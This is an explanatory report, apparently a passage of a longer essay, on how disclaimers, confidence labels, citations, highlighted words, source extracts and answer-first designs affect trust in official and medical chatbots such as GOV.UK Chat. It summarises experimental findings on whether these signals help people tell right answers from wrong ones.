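While GDS was making its warning more prominent, many AI companies' models stopped giving one on medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions drawn from common internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. O'Donnell publicised the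 finding in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*.

The starting figure is less reliable than the final one because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. The paper also reports that disclaimers on questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% is hard to reconcile with its own results. One of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a disclaimer with 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the mammograms and skin images. By a rough calculation, the average across the four models should be about 10%.

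Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give advice, and did not count suggestions to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted both, and fewer than 1% of its 908 answers had neither. The difference is clearest for Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, while 89% of its answers in the later study included a clear recommendation to seek medical help.

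In *Curbside Chatbots*, the largest recent count, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded the two kinds of statement separately. The count covers 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health.

| Study | Models | Answers stating that the AI is not a doctor or not qualified | Answers advising the person to see a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Four from 2025 | 0.97% | Not counted |
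| Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues | Four in use in July 2025 | Not reported separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | 41, mostly newer | 11% | 85% |

The 85% may be a little high because a language model did the counting. In a sample that human coders also checked, the model found a referral in 85% of cases, compared with 74% for the human coders.

Some models still give disclaimers often. Flathers and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 models gave them in fewer than 2% of answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. Grok 4.5 gave them in about half of its answers to patients and caregivers, although Grok 3 had given none in the earlier study. The rate for Google's models fell from about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% or less for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by company or generation.

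Studies also disagree on how often AI answers about medical images include disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of low back pain, found disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers about images. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 60% to 97% of answers about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model.

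Pat Pataranutaporn, who co-wrote the study in which people overtrusted GPT-3's medical answers, told O'Donnell that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the tools more. That is plausible, though the experiments on general warnings suggest the effect on any one decision may be small. Removing the advice to see a doctor would probably matter more, because that advice tells people what to do.

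A hospital or government that builds a chatbot on one of these models can't assume the model will add a warning. The institution has to write its own and check that the warning still appears after the model changes.

### Who should be responsible for errors

Critics object that warnings shift the blame for errors to users while the institution still benefits from its name. A new user of GOV.UK Chat goes through the opening messages once but sees the branding on every visit. The chatbot's terms make users responsible for checking its answers, and the consumer group Which? thinks the repeated reminders make it harder to get a penalty overturned. New York kept its MyCity chatbot online and strengthened the warning on it.

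Pataranutaporn made a similar point to O'Donnell about companies that leave users to judge medical answers for themselves: "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice." Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council objected in a comment on GDS's design work that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was "not up to scratch", and asked why GDS would risk credibility it had spent years building. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would help the team find and fix weaknesses.

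GDS's other defence is that people expect warnings about accuracy and appreciated features that made it easy to check answers at the source. This supports the checking features more than the warnings, which people may skip because they expect them. But removing the warnings would be worse, since some users believe a government chatbot can't be wrong, and a warning may be the only sign on the screen that it can be.

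An institution is therefore right to warn people, but the warning is a poor reason to make them bear the consequences of the institution's mistakes. That would be fair if the warning enabled people to avoid those mistakes, but the evidence suggests it usually doesn't.

### The same warning on every answer

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can improve calibration by correcting someone who thought the chatbot was always right, but it gives them no reason to trust the answer about a passport fee more than the one about tax on a gift.

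If a warning makes people believe every answer a little less, it has the opposite effect of the logo, which makes them believe every answer a little more. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, such a warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

A general warning can do better if it leads people to check. Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, about 100 of them wrong, and that readers accept whatever they don't check. If the warning persuades them to check one answer in five, they would check about 20 wrong answers, and if they recognised the error half the time, they would avoid about 10 mistakes. They would also check about 180 right answers, which would take some time, but they could still use those answers. How much the warning helps depends on how easily people can check an answer and how often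 they recognise an error when they do.

A warning can also vary with the answer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found that all four models advised people more strongly to seek help when their symptoms were more urgent. People can learn from this how much is at stake, but not how likely the answer is to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared disclaimers with the risk of harm in ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case had a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with how often they were potentially harmful, so readers could have learned very little about the danger from its disclaimers.

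Institutions could instead warn people about the subjects on which their chatbot is weakest. Blanchard and colleagues consider this more promising than a general warning, although they found few studies of it. In one, Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail. This made people better at spotting its errors and deciding when to rely on it, and the result held for all three kinds of task tested.

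GDS could do the same with its accuracy results for each subject. For example, a note on tax answers could explain that the chatbot doesn't use HMRC's detailed manuals and may leave out exceptions. A note on the answer about the sister could add that the rules for gifts to a spouse often don't apply to other relatives. Someone about to give away a house would then know what to look for on the linked page.

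## Do confidence labels and citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

To help people pick out wrong answers, a signal has to vary from answer to answer and reflect how likely each one is to be right. A note warning that a chatbot is weak on tax can't separate right tax answers from wrong ones, because it would appear on all of them. The two main signals chatbots offer that could help are confidence labels, which state the system's confidence in an answer, and citations, which name a page where the reader can check it.

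### What a stated confidence should mean

Researchers can test a confidence label by collecting all the answers that a system marked 80% sure and counting how many were right. If about 80% were right, and the labels at other levels are similarly accurate, the system is well calibrated. If only 60% were right, it is overconfident. One wrong answer doesn't show that the 80% label is inaccurate, because about a fifth of those answers would be wrong even if the label were accurate.

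In an invented example, a chatbot answers 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and gets 900 right. The last three columns show the confidence that three systems might attach to the same answers.

| Questions | Right answers | Well-calibrated system | Overconfident system | System with one label for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 760 (95%) | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| 200 hard | 140 (70%) | 70% | 95% | 90% |

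Suppose a reader looks up every answer marked below 90%. With the well-calibrated system, they look up 200 answers, which include 60 of the 100 errors. A random 200 would include only about 20. With the overconfident system, they look up no answers because none are marked below 90%.

Engineers often summarise calibration as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. The gap is zero for the well-calibrated system and 8.2 percentage points for the overconfident one. It is also zero for the system that marks everything 90%, although that label is no more useful than a general warning for choosing which answers to check. A useful system therefore needs confidence levels that are correct on average and differ between easy and hard questions.

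Software can calculate a confidence score from the probability the model assigned to each word, ask the model to rate its own answer, or ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that the resulting scores are often still too high when the answer is wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026) documents that asking repeatedly produces the lowest uncertainty score when a model makes the same false claim every time. If GOV.UK Chat retrieved the passage about spouses whenever someone asked about a gift to a sister, its answers would agree and the false answer would get a high confidence score.

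### How people read confidence labels

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if people know what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot with various confidence labels. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

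Someone who takes a confidence label of "85%" to mean the answer has already been checked will probably check it less than someone who takes it to mean a 15% chance of error. People may be especially likely to misread the label this way in a government app, where they could assume that officials checked the answer.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or financial planning (72%). But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for other information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Only 39 said they never verified answers.

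In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each looked at a screenshot of one conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer, and the wrong drug answer gave five times the correct starting dose. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a short label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a separate speech bubble. Others showed source icons, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed, and some showed no indicator.

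People rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers labeled low confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the label influenced their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so the labels could not help people find errors in this experiment. Well-calibrated labels would presumably have made people's ratings slightly more accurate.

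The type of indicator mattered even less. Short confidence labels and source icons received the most initial trust and percentages the least, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. The gaps were only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. People most wanted to know how confident the chatbot was on medical questions, but its confidence seemed to influence them less there than on other topics.

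The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the differences in trust between indicators disappeared. Participants now trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of confidence, so this is not strong evidence against confidence labels. Users of a real chatbot seldom find out so quickly. The small effects before participants were told are more discouraging, though participants had no decision to make and may have paid little attention to the labels.

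On average, trust also fell further after a mistake was revealed among people who had seen a high-confidence label (0.57 points, compared with 0.41 for low confidence). One interviewee, asked to imagine a wrong answer labelled high confidence, said "I'll be very mad" and would probably stop using AI. An agency that adds confidence labels before testing their calibration could lose trust it would have kept without labels.

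### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people typed ten questions of their own into a plain website and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got the top results of a web search based on the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

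People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with relevant citations most. Answers with five citations were trusted no more than answers with one.

Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), so they usually did not know whose page was cited. The extra trust came from the appearance of having a source rather than from any institution's name.

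When people did check random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking an irrelevant link may therefore remove the trust that the link added. But the comparison involves fewer than 193 answers, and people who check may be more doubtful to begin with. One participant in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People in that study who used the underlying evidence also tended to trust the AI less.

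### Borrowing an institution's name

Many chatbots show the name of the website they cite, so the citation becomes a brand cue. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in January 2026 and examined the 615 sources it cited. Established institutions accounted for 75.7% of them. Two American hospital groups, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, supplied almost 10% each, and government sites supplied 19.3%.

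The researchers defined established institutions generously, including Wikipedia, the most cited source at 10.7%, and a few news sites. Without encyclopedias and news, the share is about 64%. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to include sources with links, but this probably didn't affect the mix of sources much. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found that asking for sources raised the share of government and other public sites by only 2.1 percentage points.

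A reader who recognises the Mayo Clinic has some reason to trust its page, but still needs to know whether the answer matches the page. Jacques and colleagues did not test this. They cite 2025 research by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of AI health answers were not fully supported by their sources. Newer models may do better.

An answer can cite a genuine page and still misreport it. When GOV.UK Chat told a pensioner to keep a heating payment, it linked to the right page, but the first line of its answer was misleading. Readers see the government's name on both the app and the link, and neither shows whether the answer is true.

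A chatbot can also invoke an authority without linking to anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) give the example of an answer that begins "According to the agency's official notice" but doesn't show the notice. They analysed hundreds of thousands of real exchanges with chatbots. Of the chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may be missing some links that users saw, so the true gap is probably smaller.

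Institutions that let a chatbot search the open web may not control which sources it cites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service whose instructions to the model included a list of trusted sites. The list doubled the share of citations that came from those sites, but about four in five still came from elsewhere. GOV.UK Chat avoids this problem because it can retrieve only GOV.UK pages.

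### "Check this answer"

GDS first listed the pages behind each GOV.UK Chat answer so that its developers could see what the software had retrieved. In testing, users followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and treated the pages as a sign of credibility. GDS turned the list into a feature called "check this answer", which links to the pages the model used.

GDS expects any major differences between an answer and its source to be clear to users. That may be true when the page gives a different fee or date, but it is less likely in the case of the gift to a sister, where the line that contradicts the chatbot is easy to miss.

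The links also make every answer look credible. They all lead to GOV.UK, so a wrong answer has the same kind of citation as a right one, and people can tell the two apart only by reading the linked page. GDS has not published how often people do this.

On other services, people seldom open cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing records and found that only 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. People using a government app for their tax may check sources more often than people doing general web searches. Still, the low click rate is hard to reconcile with the survey in which almost everyone said they verify AI answers at least sometimes.

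### Links help the people who use them

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence about citations. In this experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

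| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links without an explanation made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a calibration signal should. An explanation without links made people more likely to accept both. The study used questions chosen because most people get them wrong, so the false answers often seemed more plausible than the true ones.

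GOV.UK Chat's answers usually have both an explanation and links. When answers in the experiment also had both, people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Across all questions, those who opened a link spent about twice as long on the task (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet when Theta was wrong, almost two-thirds of the people who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

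### Highlighting doubtful words

Software can highlight the words the model was least sure of, instead of rating the whole answer, so that readers know which parts to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 US graduates without medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red.

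Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about the same amount when the AI was right (82.7% to 88.6%) as when it was wrong (51.7% to 57.3%), so people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their own accuracy stayed at about 65%. A drawback of showing scores for each step was that people opened links only a little over half as often as those who saw no scores. Neither the scores for steps nor those for whole answers made people more accurate.

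*SpanUQ* suggests one reason a warning colour would make people agree more: readers may think someone has checked the text that is not highlighted. In the answer about the sister, a model might highlight an unusual word and leave the false statement unmarked. A highlighted word may also be part of a true statement, because a word's probability depends partly on how many other ways the sentence could have been phrased.

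Highlighting had the opposite effect in Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), *To Rely or Not to Rely*, a 400-person experiment that also tested a disclaimer. On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the AI's rejected wrong advice 62% of the time with highlighting and 44% without it. They also followed right advice less often (52% compared with 66%), though the drop could be due to chance. They took longer to consider the advice and found it less accurate and less helpful. The plain disclaimer arguably did better on these questions, since people rejected more wrong advice without following less right advice.

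Because most of a good chatbot's answers are right, highlighting can lead users to reject many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose that users initially disagree with 1,000 of its answers, of which 900 are right. If the figures for the logic questions held, highlighting would lead them to reject 18 more wrong answers and 126 more right ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

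### Showing the source text

People may check more if the relevant part of the source appears beside the answer. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted this because it would save them from searching the page. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 162 US adults, who judged AI-generated claims about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the claim, and a third saw an explanation from a second AI.

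The last two columns below are rough calculations from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three extracts | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

People judged each answer about 13 seconds faster with extracts than with the full article, and were about as accurate overall. With extracts, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. They were fastest with the AI explanation, but by far the worst at spotting errors. The researchers had told the second AI, which wrote the explanations, to justify each answer. This probably made the explanations more misleading, though the AI sometimes disagreed with the answer anyway.

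*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a data-analysis chatbot, citations that opened the steps behind a claim made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate than when the claims had no explanation.

These results are the most promising for official chatbots, but extracts need to be chosen carefully. Irons and colleagues chose paragraphs that shared words with the answer. That method could pick the passage about spouses for the question about a gift to a sister, which would seem to confirm the error. People judging lists and summaries also did somewhat worse with extracts than with the full article, though this difference could be due to chance. GDS could reduce the risk by always showing the sentences that say who a rule applies to, such as the line saying that the normal rules apply to gifts to others.

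Participants in this experiment also had to find errors, and the researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the material. The results therefore show how well extracts work for people who are already checking. An extract that is visible without a click might also reach users who just want an answer, but the experiment didn't test anyone in that position.

### Asking people to decide first

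Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts the habit of accepting whatever answer appears. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

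People often follow wrong AI advice even after answering the question themselves. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered each question before seeing the advice, yet on the logic questions they still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it appeared without any warning or highlighting. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much this step helped. Doctors in the dermatology experiment also answered first, and wrong advice still swayed some of them.

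Bo and colleagues also tested a stricter version, in which the AI gave its reasoning but withheld its conclusion, so people had to work out the answer themselves. When they estimated the number of beans in a jar, the share who were not swayed at all by bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. But the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt.

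These methods suit people who know something about the subject. A doctor could write down what they would tell a patient before opening an AI draft, which might make a planted error easier to notice. Someone who asks a government chatbot about tax usually has only a guess. If they wrongly guess that a gift to a sister is tax-free and the chatbot gives the same wrong answer, they may end up more confident than if they had never guessed.

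### Tests under an institution's name

Of these signals, only "check this answer" appears to have been tested under an institution's name, and GDS has not reported a comparison with a version without the links. The experiments on links, highlighting, extracts and first judgements used an invented assistant, ChatGPT or an unnamed AI, and Warren and colleagues used an unbranded chatbot.

The name could change the results considerably, though the two effects suggested here are guesses that haven't been tested. People who think a government chatbot can't be wrong have little reason to open its links, so links might help less under a crown logo than they did with Theta. Low-confidence labels might help more, because people may take them more seriously when an institution they trust admits doubt about its own answer.

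GDS's assessors already rate samples of answers for accuracy, so GDS could compare how often users opened the links under accurate and inaccurate answers without a new experiment. If users opened them equally often, they would be checking without any sense of which answers needed it, and GDS would have good reason to try showing the source's decisive sentence on the screen.
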